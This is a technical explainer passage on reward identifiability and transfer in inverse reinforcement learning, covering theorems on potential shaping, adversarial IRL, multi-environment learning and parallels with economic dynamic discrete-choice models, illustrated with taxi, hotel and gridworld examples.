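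This ambiguity does no harm in the source environment. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, successor redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. Every reward that fits a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy demonstrator therefore ranks policies correctly there.

An optimal demonstrator reveals less, because its choices show which actions are best but not by how much. Formally, a reward r₂ has the same optimal actions as r₁ if there is a function ψ of states such that

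E[r₂(s,a,s') + γψ(s')] ≤ ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under r₁. Here ψ is the value function for r₂, and the learner is free to choose it. The drivers' use of the main road, for example, doesn't show whether the side streets are better or worse than a half-hour detour, which would matter if the firm told its cars to avoid the main road. Even the optimal policies are certain only if the demonstrator sometimes takes every optimal action. If two routes are equally good and a driver always takes the same one, a learner may conclude that the other is worse.

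### Any change in the dynamics

Suppose a demonstrator chooses between a sure reward of 2 and an action that leads to either of two outcomes with probability ½. The action has an expected reward of 1 whether the outcomes have rewards of 1 and 1 or 101 and −99. In both cases, the demonstrator prefers the sure reward and, at temperature 1, chooses it 73% of the time.

Now suppose the probabilities change to 0.51 and 0.49. With the first pair of rewards, the risky action is still worth 1. With the second, it is worth 0.51 × 101 − 0.49 × 99 = 3, so it beats the sure reward. A machine that learned the wrong pair loses 1 per choice on average, because it takes the risky action if it learned 101 and −99 when the true rewards are 1 and 1, and takes the sure reward if it made the opposite error.

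Even with a smaller change in the odds, the action's value in the target environment is undetermined. Rewards of 1 + x and 1 − x average 1 at even odds, whatever x is. At odds of 0.51 to 0.49, they average 1 + 0.02x, which could be any value because the learner can't observe x. If the odds moved by only a tenth as much, an x ten times as large would change the average by the same amount.

Skalse and Abate prove this for any number of outcomes. They look for a reward whose average equals the observed value under the old probabilities and any chosen value under the new ones. This gives two linear equations, which always have a solution because two different probability distributions are linearly independent. So if the target's dynamics differ from the source's for even one action in one state, some reward that fits the demonstrator's behaviour has different optimal policies in the target. The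 proof covers all three demonstrator models, and any other in which behaviour depends on the reward only through the values of actions.

They also use a standardised measure, called a STARC distance, of how different the rewards that fit can be. A distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically in the target, and the maximum, 1, means that they rank them in exactly opposite orders. After any change in the dynamics, however small, the rewards that fit a demonstrator's behaviour include pairs whose distance is arbitrarily close to 1. In the one-step example, the action is worth 201 in the target if x is 10,000 and −199 if x is −10,000. When two rewards are nearly 1 apart, at least one must be about 0.5 or more away from the true reward. The learner need not end up with the opposite of the true reward, because the true reward may lie between the two.

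Skalse (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of two rewards that produce the same behaviour in the source environment but are exact opposites in the target. An agent moves around a grid whose edges wrap round. In the source, the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. The first reward gives 1 for each of the three rightward moves and −1 for each of the three leftward ones. The second gives −1 for moving straight right and 3 and 1 for the two rightward diagonals, with the signs reversed for the mirror-image leftward moves. Both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down, so the agent behaves identically under either.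 In the target, the floor is not slippery and the agent always moves straight, so it heads right under the first reward and left under the second.

As long as the discount factor stays the same, successor redistribution is the only obstacle to using a learned reward in a new environment. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping and a positive multiple rank policies identically under all dynamics, so a learner that had ruled out successor redistribution could use its reward in any environment. Other data can help rule it out. A passenger asked to compare a clear run with a jammed one would judge the two outcomes separately, and recordings from a city with a different jam rate would give a second equation for the two unknown rewards.

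### A change of discount factor

Potential shaping causes a similar failure when the machine discounts the future differently from the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a three-state example. From the start, an agent can go directly to the end or pass through a middle state first. Suppose moving to the middle state earns 2 and every other move earns nothing, so the route through the middle state is better at any discount factor.

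Suppose the reward for entering the middle state rises by 90 and the reward for leaving it, one step later, falls by 100. A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 gains nothing from the change, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, and behaves as before. For a machine with a discount factor of 0.95, the change is worth 90 − 95 = −5, so it goes directly to the end and misses the 2.

In general, if the repayment is X, the demonstrator's discount factor is γ₁ and the machine's is γ₂, the machine misvalues the middle state by (γ₁ − γ₂)X. At 0.95, any X above 40 reverses the decision. At 0.901, X must exceed 2,000, but the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't rule that out either. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change of discount factor, the rewards that fit again include pairs at a distance arbitrarily close to 1, except in environments where actions have no influence on the next state, so no choice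 trades reward now against reward later.

Such a mismatch is easy to create by accident. Skalse and Abate note that reinforcement-learning researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that it is often hard to tell afterwards which value produced a given policy.

### When the learner has the wrong model of the demonstrator

So far the learner has known exactly how the demonstrator chooses. Skalse and Abate also ask how wrong the learner's model of the demonstrator can be before the learned reward misranks policies even in the source environment. The only errors that leave the ranking correct are a wrong temperature in the Boltzmann-rational model and a wrong weight α in the maximum causal entropy model. These errors only rescale the whole reward, which does not change the ranking. A wrong temperature caused trouble at the taxi junction because the learner had already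 fixed the reward for a minute of travel, so the whole error fell on the reward for a hard turn.

The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates more error if the learner needs only the optimal policies. It then works for any demonstrator who, in each state, has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones. Some maximum causal entropy demonstrators don't meet this condition. For example, the cautious traveller may take the direct train more often than the best route. The optimality model tolerates no error.

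None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even for finding the optimal policies. Suppose jams occur on two trips in ten, but drivers believe they occur on one in ten and still act as if the main road were worth −7. A learner that knows the real rate, and knows that a clear run is worth −6, solves 0.8 × (−6) + 0.2 × j = −7 and concludes that a jam is worth j = −11 instead of −16. In the city with jams on six trips in ten, it values the main road at −9 and wrongly prefers it to the side streets. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the error in the dynamics or the discount factor, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the learned reward and the true one.

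All three models assume that the demonstrator discounts exponentially, multiplying the value of a reward by the same γ for each step of delay. Psychologists and economists have found that people's choices fit hyperbolic discounting better, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose a driver divides the value of a fare by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Offered 10 today or 15 tomorrow, the driver compares 10 with 7.5 and takes the 10. Offered 10 in ten days or 15 in eleven, the driver compares 0.91 with 1.25 and waits for the 15. Under exponential discounting, the first choice requires a γ below ⅔ and the second a γ above ⅔, so whatever γ the learner assumes, it has to treat one of the choices as a mistake or as a peculiarity of the reward.

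In these models, people also care only about average reward, although real people often avoid risk. If the main road jams on two trips in ten, its average reward is −8, while the side streets give −10. A driver who dislikes uncertainty may still take the side streets. A learner that ignores risk aversion must then infer that a hard turn is worth more than +1, or that a jam has a reward below −26. If it infers the first, cars using the learned reward will seek out hard turns in any city.

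More realistic models of human behaviour reduce errors in the inferred reward but can't be expected to eliminate them. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that wrong models can cause large errors, and that the errors shrink as the models improve. Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if an algorithm learns both the biases and the reward from the same behaviour, and prefers the simplest combined explanation, some unsatisfactory explanations will always fit.

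Small errors in the recorded policy can also reverse the inferred preference. At temperature 1, a driver who values the main road 0.02 above the side streets takes it 50.5% of the time, and a driver with the opposite preference takes it 49.5% of the time. Telling them apart reliably would take tens of thousands of trips, yet their rewards rank the routes in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every model in which small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not help, because potential shaping can make a reward larger without affecting behaviour. The harm from a mistake depends on why the drivers choose almost at random. It is small if they are nearly indifferent, but could be large if they are merely careless.

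### Worst cases and likely cases

The impossibility theorems are worst-case results that place no restrictions on the reward. They prove that some reward fits the observed behaviour but fails in the target environment, but they don't show that an algorithm would learn that reward. For example, few algorithms would infer rewards of 101 and −99 from the behaviour of someone who usually turned down an action worth 1.

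A preference for simple rewards is not enough to ensure that the learned reward works in the target. Skalse and Abate show that every true reward, however ordinary, produces the same behaviour in the original environment as some reward that fails in the target. Always picking the simplest reward works when the true reward is simple but can go badly wrong when it isn't. In the taxi problem, the simplest reward that fits is −7 for the main road whether or not it jams, which leads to the wrong route in the target.

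The theorems may no longer apply if the true reward and the learned one both belong to a restricted class. For example, two rewards that depend only on the state and the action cannot differ only by successor redistribution, as Skalse and colleagues also note. But such a restriction is useful only if the demonstrators' reward satisfies it. The taxi drivers' reward does not satisfy this one, because they dislike the jam, and their choice of road does not determine whether there will be one.

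## Restricting the form of the reward so that it transfers

Even if the demonstrators' reward does depend only on the state and the action, restricting the learned reward to that form does not guarantee that it transfers. Suppose the bridge has a potential of 100 and the discount factor is 0.9. A learner can add 90 to the reward for any turn that leads onto the bridge and subtract 100 from the reward for every action on it, without affecting behaviour in the source. If roadworks in the target send one of those turns somewhere else, the car gets the extra 90 without later losing the 100. Potential shaping is harmless under new dynamics only if the 90 is a reward for reaching the bridge, because a reward for the turn depends on where the turn led in the source.

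A stricter assumption is that the reward depends only on the current state. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, such a reward consists of 20 numbers, and the demonstrator's policy places 80 constraints on them.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this assumption. Suppose the true reward r(s) and the learned reward r'(s) produce the same behaviour in a maximum causal entropy demonstrator. They can then differ only by shaping with some potential f, averaged over next states:

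r'(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s')] − f(s).

Neither reward depends on the action, so the expected potential of the next state, E[f(s')], must be the same for every action available in s. If each action has only one possible result, all states the agent can reach from s in one step must have the same potential. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Their decomposability condition requires all states to be linked. The potential is then the same in every state, so the learned reward equals the true reward plus a constant, which doesn't affect any decision.

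A chessboard on which every move goes one square up, down or sideways fails the condition. Every move changes the colour of the agent's square, so no square leads to both black and white squares, and the two colours are never linked. A learner could add a bonus to every black square without changing the agent's behaviour, because the agent has to alternate colours. In a target environment where the agent can stand still, the bonus might lead it to stay on a black square forever.

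The method trains a policy and a classifier, called the discriminator, against each other. The discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator and not from the policy:

D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / (exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s)).

Here f is a learned function and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. In each round, the policy generates new behaviour, and logistic regression adjusts f to separate that behaviour from the demonstrations. The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, D is ½ everywhere, so f equals log π.

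Without further restrictions, this f is of little use in a new city. Drivers at the junction take the main road 95% of the time, so f is about −0.05 for the main road and −3.05 for the side streets. The main road stays 3 ahead however often it jams, and a car that optimises f merely copies the drivers' policy. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

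The function g is the reward to use in the target environment. The function h absorbs the shaping, and the target agent does not need h. Fu and colleagues prove that if the dynamics are deterministic and decomposable, and the true reward depends only on the state, then g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the value of each state plus a constant.

Fu and colleagues tested the method in two simulated tasks that were small by today's standards. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze by going round the left of a wall during training and round the right during testing. In the second, they learned a reward from a four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Their reported scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

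| What the agent used in the new setting | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Learned state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Learned state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied from the demonstrator | −29.9 | −58.8 |

With the state-only reward, the agent in the maze did almost as well as with the true one. The disabled ant learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, but scored only 41% as much as an ant trained on the true reward. Agents trained on the state-action reward did about as badly as the copied policy, and in the maze that reward led the point towards the old path, which was now blocked.

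### When actions have uncertain results

Fu and colleagues state their general theorem for random dynamics too, but the argument fails there, because two actions can have the same average potential even if they lead to states with different potentials. If a clear run, a jam and the side streets are treated as three states, they are linked, because the junction leads to all three in one step. Yet the rewards of −8 for a clear run and +2 for a jam also depend only on the state, and they fit the drivers' choices but fail in the target.

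Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced decomposability with a condition on the rank of a matrix. Let P contain the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the demonstrator's policy, let I be the identity matrix and let |S| be the number of states. Their condition is

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

and they describe it as necessary and sufficient when the discount factor approaches 1. They also prove that large, randomly drawn transition matrices meet it with high probability. They conclude that when state-only rewards have transferred poorly, the fault lay with the training algorithm.

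However, the rank condition cannot be sufficient, because P averages over the demonstrator's actions and so doesn't show how their effects differ. An example that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour devised for another purpose meets both this condition and decomposability. It has two states and two actions, and both actions lead to the first state with probability 0.75 and to the second with probability 0.25. The demonstrator earns 1 in the second state but chooses at random, since its choice doesn't affect where it goes next. A reward of −1 in the second state explains this behaviour equally well, but an agent that optimised it would avoid the second state in any environment where its actions gave it the choice.

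Fu and colleagues' equation implies a condition that does work, which is that if a potential's expected next value is the same for every action in each state, the potential must be constant. The junction would meet this condition for its three outcomes if drivers had a third road with the same kinds of clear runs and jams but a different jam rate. The condition almost always holds when an environment has several actions with randomly drawn effects. This explains why Fu and colleagues recovered the true reward in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions.

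Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the training algorithm matters. The experiments covered five transfers between mazes and between ants, including one to an ant with legs twice as long. The best version learned the reward with an on-policy algorithm, which uses only data from the current policy. It then trained a policy in the target environment with an off-policy algorithm, which reuses old data. This version performed nearly as well in all five transfers as an agent trained on the true reward. Versions that learned the reward with the off-policy algorithm did poorly.

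### What a state-only reward cannot express

Passengers dislike hard braking, but if the state records only the car's speed, no state-only reward can represent that dislike. Consider two trips with these speeds in successive periods:

- 60, 40, 20, 40, 60
- 60, 20, 40, 40, 60

Both trips include two periods at 60, two at 40 and one at 20. Without discounting, every state-only reward gives them the same total, although the second trip begins with a sudden drop from 60 to 20. If the demonstrators avoid such drops, a learner limited to state-only rewards has to explain their behaviour in some other way. For example, it might reward driving at 40, which would make the car slow down on empty roads as well.

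Fu and colleagues' results on tasks without transfer are consistent with such a drawback. In a simulated running task called half-cheetah, their method scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a state-action reward, while the demonstrator scored 1,811.

An engineer can avoid the problem by adding the previous speed to the state. Decomposability then fails, because every state that a car travelling at 60 can reach next has 60 as its previous speed, so states with different previous speeds are never linked. The potential could therefore depend on the previous speed. This does no harm as long as the car in the target also records its previous speed correctly, because the learned reward then contains a term γφ(current speed) − φ(previous speed), which cancels over a journey under any such dynamics. Transfer depends on whether the reward can express what the demonstrators care about,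 and whether any remaining ambiguity affects decisions in the target.

### Why small changes can be safe after all

Skalse and Abate proved that any change in the dynamics, however small, can make a reward learned from one demonstrator fail badly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a small enough change costs little, even if the reward also depends on the action. Let D be the greatest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers possible, and let ε̂ be the most by which the demonstrator falls short of the optimum for the learned reward in the source. The learned reward is then ε-transferable to the target, with

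ε = (2/η) × max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ}.

The largest principal angle, θ, measures how much the target's dynamics differ from the source's. The constants η and σ depend on the regulariser and the environment. With unlimited data, ε̂ is zero, and the bound shrinks to zero as the target's dynamics approach the source's.

The two results are compatible because they allow different rewards and measure failure differently.

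| Result | Rewards allowed | Measure of failure | After a small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and Abate | Any function of state, action and next state | Difference in how rewards rank policies | Can be nearly as bad as possible |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Functions of state and action, within a distance D of each other | True reward lost | Small loss |

The limit on the potential's size is essential. Suppose a turn that always led onto the bridge in the source leads there only 99% of the time in the target. The learned reward still adds 90 for the turn, but the expected deduction that later offsets it falls to 89.1, so the turn looks 0.9 better than it is. If the bridge had a potential of 10,000, the error would be 90. Without a limit, for any change in the odds, some reward that fits the demonstrations will produce a large error, even if rewards depend only on states and actions.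 Limiting the potential makes the error shrink in proportion to the change.

The measure of failure matters because Skalse and Abate's distance ignores the scale of the rewards. A reversed ranking of policies counts as a severe failure even if the policies differ very little in reward. By contrast, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem gives an upper bound on the loss, but if D is large, that bound could exceed the largest possible loss and would then guarantee nothing.

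The guarantee can also become uninformative after modest changes in the dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that sin θ is at most γ/(1−γ) × √(|S|/|A|) × ‖P − P⁰‖, where |A| is the number of actions and the last term is the size of the change from the source dynamics P⁰ to the target dynamics P. With 20 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this limit is 18 times the size of the change. Moving four percentage points of probability from one next state to another, for a single action in a single state, raises the limit above 1, where it no longer constrains a sine. The actual angle may be smaller, and a firm that knows both sets of dynamics can calculate it. But the firm cannot learn D from behaviour in the source, so it needs some other reason to believe that the drivers' rewards lie within such a range.

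### Predictions that do not require the true payoffs

Economists encountered the same ambiguity in models of dynamic discrete choice, where people or firms repeatedly choose among a few options, such as entering or leaving a market. Each option has a payoff that depends on the current state, plus a random shock the researcher cannot see. Under the most common assumption about the shocks, choices follow the same exponential rule as a maximum causal entropy demonstrator's. Rust showed in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, that many different sets of payoffs fit the same choices. With A options and X states, there are AX payoffs but only (A − 1)X independent choice probabilities, so the choices leave X payoffs undetermined.

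Researchers usually fill the gap by setting some payoff to zero, which they call a normalisation. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, worked out how this affects the other estimates. One of their examples is a hotel chain that decides each year whether to operate in a town. It pays an entry cost to open and a fixed cost every year it operates, and it receives a scrap value when it closes and sells the property. Researchers can infer only two combinations of the three from the chain's choices: the entry cost minus the scrap value, and the fixed cost plus the entry cost minus the discounted scrap value.

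Suppose the true entry cost is 150, the scrap value 100 and the fixed cost 10, with a discount factor of 0.9. Opening for one year and then closing has a net cost of 150 + 10 − 0.9 × 100 = 70, before any income from guests. The table gives predictions of how that net cost would respond to three changes under two common normalisations. The predictions come from applying Aguirregabiria and Suzuki's formulas to these invented numbers.

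| | True payoffs | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 150 | 50 | 250 |
| Scrap value | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Fixed cost | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Net cost of opening for one year | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| …with an entry subsidy of 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| …with a 20% cut in the entry cost | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| …with a 10% risk that the property is destroyed | 79 | 70 | 88 |

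All three columns predict the same behaviour today and the same response to a fixed subsidy, but their predictions differ for the other two changes. Potential shaping explains why. Setting the scrap value to zero is equivalent to assigning a potential of 100 to owning a hotel. This adds 90 to the payoff from opening, subtracts 100 from the payoff from closing and subtracts 10 from each year in between, just as a bridge with the same potential would.

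A subsidy of 20 doesn't change this shaping, so the shaping still cancels. A percentage cut in the entry cost also rescales the part that came from shaping, so the shaping no longer cancels. The risk of destruction changes the dynamics, so an owner who collected the 90 on opening may never repay the 100.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give a general test for which predictions, or counterfactuals, are the same for every payoff that fits the data. The main cases are as follows:

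| Change | Does past behaviour determine the response? |
|---|---|
| Adding a known amount to a payoff | Yes |
| Removing an option | Yes, if the remaining states change as before |
| Changing payoffs by a percentage | Only under restrictive conditions |
| Giving one group the payoffs of another | Only in special cases |
| Changing the dynamics | Generally not |

Kalouptsidi and colleagues credit the result on dynamics to two 2014 papers, one by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki and the other by Norets and Tang. Norets and Tang also showed that multiplying every payoff by the same number and then adding known amounts is harmless.

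In the taxi firm's case, a car with any reward that fits noisily optimal drivers will therefore respond correctly to a new toll on the main road, provided the firm knows how much the toll reduces the reward. The car will also choose correctly among the remaining routes if the city closes one. The last row of the table covers a change in the jam rate.

An incorrect normalisation can reverse the predicted effect of a policy. If the hotel's scrap value were 160, setting it to zero would give an estimated entry cost of −10, and a 20% "cut" would raise that to −8, making opening more expensive. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found such a reversal in a study of American farmland. An earlier model had set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero, an assumption they could reject after adding data on land prices. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response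 to a lasting change in crop returns. But they gave different predictions for the effect of higher replanting costs, such as those caused by a fertiliser tax, and in some cases the predicted effects had opposite signs.

Assuming a form for payoffs can make more predictions possible, as it does for learned rewards. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that most published predictions about changes in the volatility or long-run average of market conditions are determined if we accept the studies' assumptions about the form of payoffs. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) examines how restrictions on payoffs can also help identify the discount factor.

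Weaker assumptions can still narrow the range of predictions. If the hotel's scrap value is s, the entry cost must be 50 + s and the fixed cost 20 − 0.1s. If neither the scrap value nor the fixed cost is negative, s lies between 0 and 200. The net cost of opening for a year is then between 70 and 88 under the risk of destruction, and between 20 and 60 after the 20% cut in the entry cost. The two normalisations give the ends of these ranges. Data on hotel sale prices could narrow them further. For example, a price of 100 after selling costs would give a net cost of 79 with the risk and 40 with the cut.

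## Learning the reward from several environments

A second way to narrow the range is to observe the same preferences at work in another environment. Suppose drivers in another city have the same preferences as those in the source, but the main road there jams on three trips in ten instead of one. The learner knows that the side streets are worth −10, and it infers the value of the main road from how often drivers choose it. It gets −7 in the first city and −9 in the other. If c is the reward for a clear run and j the reward for a jam, then

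0.9c + 0.1j = −7
0.7c + 0.3j = −9.

Each equation has infinitely many solutions, but only c = −6 and j = −16 solve both. In the target city, where six trips in ten are jammed, these rewards give the main road its correct value of −12, so the car takes the side streets.

### When two environments are enough

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that the demonstrators follow maximum causal entropy policies, which the learner knows exactly. It also assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action, so a jam has to count as a separate state. Under these assumptions, behaviour in one environment determines the reward up to potential shaping.

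A second environment helps because the effect of shaping depends on where actions lead. In the bridge example, shaping added 90 to the reward for a turn that always led onto the bridge. If the turn leads there only half the time in the second city, the same shaping adds 45. A learner that had wrongly added 90 would overestimate how often drivers in the second city take the turn. The only errors still possible are those that leave behaviour unchanged in both cities.

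Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit Rolland and colleagues (2022) with a simple test of whether that intersection is small enough:

rank[E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

The matrices P⁰ and P¹ contain the transition probabilities of the two environments, with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each next state. E has the same shape, with a 1 where the column matches the row's state and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying E − γP by a vector of potentials φ gives φ(s) − γ𝔼[φ(s')] for every state and action, which is potential shaping with the sign reversed. The columns of E − γP⁰ therefore span all the reward changes that leave behaviour in the first environment unchanged, and the columns of E − γP¹ span those for the second.

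The square brackets place the two matrices side by side, which gives 2|S| columns. The rank is the number of independent columns, so it falls by one for each independent change that the two environments have in common. They always share at least one, because adding a constant to every reward never affects behaviour. The rank is therefore at most 2|S| − 1, and a pair of environments that reaches this maximum determines the reward up to a constant. With 20 states, the rank must be 39, and a rank of 36 would leave three kinds of error besides the constant.

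Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2023 that a reward of unrestricted form transfers exactly to all small variations of an environment only when the learner knows the reward up to a constant. Passing the rank test is therefore very valuable, because the reward then works under any dynamics.

Two demonstrators with different discount factors can serve the same purpose if their actions have sufficiently varied effects, because shaping that cancels at one discount factor does not cancel at another. Cao and colleagues also describe work by Amin, Jiang and Singh showing that observing a demonstrator who always acts optimally, in several well-chosen environments, determines a state-only reward up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor.

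### Two demonstrators who fit the opposite reward

The rank test assumes perfect knowledge of the demonstrators' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add a second environment to their two-state example to show how badly the test can mislead a learner that has only finitely many demonstrations. The true reward is 1 in the second state and 0 in the first. In the original environment, every action leads to the first state with probability 0.75, so the negative of the true reward fits equally well. In the new environment, that probability is 0.25, except that one action taken in the first state raises it slightly, to 0.25 + β.

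For any β above zero, the rank is 3, which is 2|S| − 1, so the pair passes. But if β is 0.01, the choice of action in the first state of the new environment makes very little difference. A demonstrator there should avoid the action that tends to keep it in that state, but it does so only 50.2% of the time. With the opposite reward, −1 in the second state, it would avoid that action 49.8% of the time. Telling the two rewards apart reliably would take more than 100,000 observed choices, so a learner could settle on the negative of the true reward and find both demonstrators almost perfectly optimal for it.

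Now suppose the learner uses this reward where actions matter more. An agent in the first state can stay or move to the second, which it can never leave. The best policy moves quickly, but an agent with the learned reward stays about 96% of the time at each step. The loss is about 4.81 when the agent is equally likely to start in either state. An agent that starts in the first state loses about 9.6 out of a possible 15.5, including the bonus for randomness. (The formula printed in the paper for these dynamics would give a loss of only about 1.1, but the reported figure matches the dynamics described here.)

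The two original environments reveal almost the same information because a demonstrator's choices have hardly any effect in either, even though the chance of reaching the first state is 75% in one and about 25% in the other. A firm choosing a second city should therefore look for one where the drivers' choices have different consequences. A city where every road is equally slow would add little, even if it looked very different from the first.

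### From a yes-or-no test to an angle

Even when choices matter, small errors in the learner's estimates can cause large errors in the target if the environments it learns from are too similar. Suppose the second city's jam rate is 11% instead of 30%, so the main road is worth −7.1 there and −7 in the source. If the learner's estimate is 0.05 too low in the source and 0.05 too high in the second city, both estimates are −7.05. They imply that jams do no harm and that the main road is worth −7.05 in the target too. With a jam rate of 30%, the same errors give estimates of −7.05 and −8.95, which imply a value of −11.8 in the target, close to the true −12.

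Cao and colleagues had already warned that their method would be unstable if the equations from the two environments were nearly redundant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. Each environment has a space of reward changes that don't affect behaviour in it. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. The second, θ₂, is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair. The first is always zero because both spaces contain the constant reward changes. θ₂ is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, and a larger θ₂ means the two environments are further from violating it.

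Their theorem states that if both demonstrators come within ε̂ of the optimum for the learned reward, that reward is ε-transferable to every possible set of dynamics, with

ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)].

As before, η and σ depend on the regulariser and the environment. The proof can be pictured geometrically in the two-state example. If we ignore constants, each demonstrator confines the reward to a strip around a line, and the true and learned rewards both lie where the two strips cross. This overlap is a small square when the strips cross at a right angle, but it becomes a long, thin diamond when they are nearly parallel, so the two rewards can be far apart. Reducing θ₂ from 60° to 6° makes the bound about 91 times larger.

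This guarantee requires a large angle between two sources and places no condition on the target, unlike the guarantee for a single demonstrator, which required a small angle between source and target. However, the bound is far too loose to certify a reward in practice. With the usual entropy regulariser, it contains the factor exp(2R/((1−γ)τ)), where R is the largest reward allowed, γ is the discount factor and τ is the temperature. If R and τ are both 1 and γ is 0.9, that factor alone is about 485 million. The factor grows as τ falls and demonstrators become less noisy, because people who almost never choose worse actions reveal little about how much worse those actions are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that these constants describe the worst case and might be improved.

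Their experiment tests the qualitative prediction on a grid of 36 squares with four moves. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind, which pushed them an extra square with probability 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The learner received between 1,000 and a million demonstrations of 100 steps each. It was then tested in a south wind, and on a windless grid where the controls had changed so that, for example, "up" moved the agent right. Over ten random rewards, stronger winds gave larger angles, more accurate rewards and smaller losses in both tests, and the benefit was greater on the grid with changed controls. But the learner needed a great many demonstrations to determine just 144 rewards, because with fewer it fitted noise in the sample.

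### Choosing which environments to observe

If demonstrations are expensive, it pays to choose the environments well. Villin and colleagues consider a learner that can choose from a fixed set of dynamics, as when a driving simulator offers several road conditions, and then watches an expert in the one it picked. Their method has two phases:

1. During the warm-up, the learner goes through the available environments in turn. It estimates a reward under which a noisily optimal agent would behave, on average, like the expert in each of them.
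2. In the active phase, the learner uses its current estimate to work out how much another demonstration in each environment would add to what it already knows. It requests one from the most informative environment, updates the estimate and repeats.

An environment is informative if small changes in an uncertain part of the reward would noticeably change the expert's behaviour. At the taxi junction, suppose the learner knows from the source city that the main road is worth −7 there, but not how that value divides between clear runs and jams. The information from one more trip, this time in a new city, is proportional to p(1 − p)(q − 0.1)², where q is the new city's jam rate and p is the share of its drivers who take the main road. The last factor is larger the more the city's jam rate differs from the source's 10%, and p(1 − p) is largest when drivers are evenly divided. The best choice is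 a city with a jam rate of about 50%. A trip in that city provides about 30 times as much information as one in a city with a rate of 20%, and 16 times as much as one in a city where the road always jams, so almost everyone avoids it.

After the warm-up, the bound on the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound grows with the number of independent features of the reward that the environments can reveal, but does not depend on how many environments are available. The corresponding bound for taking environments in turn grows with the number of environments, so in theory active choice is better only when there are more environments than such features.

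For a target outside the set, the bound has a second term that only a wider choice of environments can reduce, no matter how many demonstrations are collected. This term covers the parts of the reward that matter in the target but that none of the available environments reveals. For example, if no city in the set ever floods, more trips will not show how drivers feel about floods.

In simulations, active choice helped most when the environments varied irregularly. The table gives the worst losses of four methods under new dynamics, taken from the experiment that compared learned rewards with cloned policies.

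| How the learner used the ten training environments | Evenly varied | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One policy imitating experts in several environments | 0.049 | 0.245 |

The choice of environments mattered little in the evenly varied collection. The theorem does not explain the larger gain in the irregular collection, because there were only ten environments and the reward had at least 80 independent features to learn.

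Active choice saved the most demonstrations in a set of 100 random mazes, where the version without a warm-up needed 20 to match what taking turns achieved with 100. The two-phase method, which used a third of its budget on the warm-up, caught up after about 60. So the warm-up, which the proof requires, slowed learning in practice. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same.

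### When the assumptions about the demonstrator are wrong

Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows the expert's temperature. A wrong temperature only rescales the reward, which is harmless if the target agent always takes the best action. But in their framework the target agent is also noisy, so the rescaling makes it act too randomly or too consistently, and more demonstrations do not correct this. The extra loss grows at most with the square of the relative error, so it can be 25 times as large when the temperature is wrong by half as when it is wrong by a tenth. This reasoning holds only if the temperature is wrong by the same factor everywhere. If drivers are more careless in one city than in another, no single rescaling fits both.

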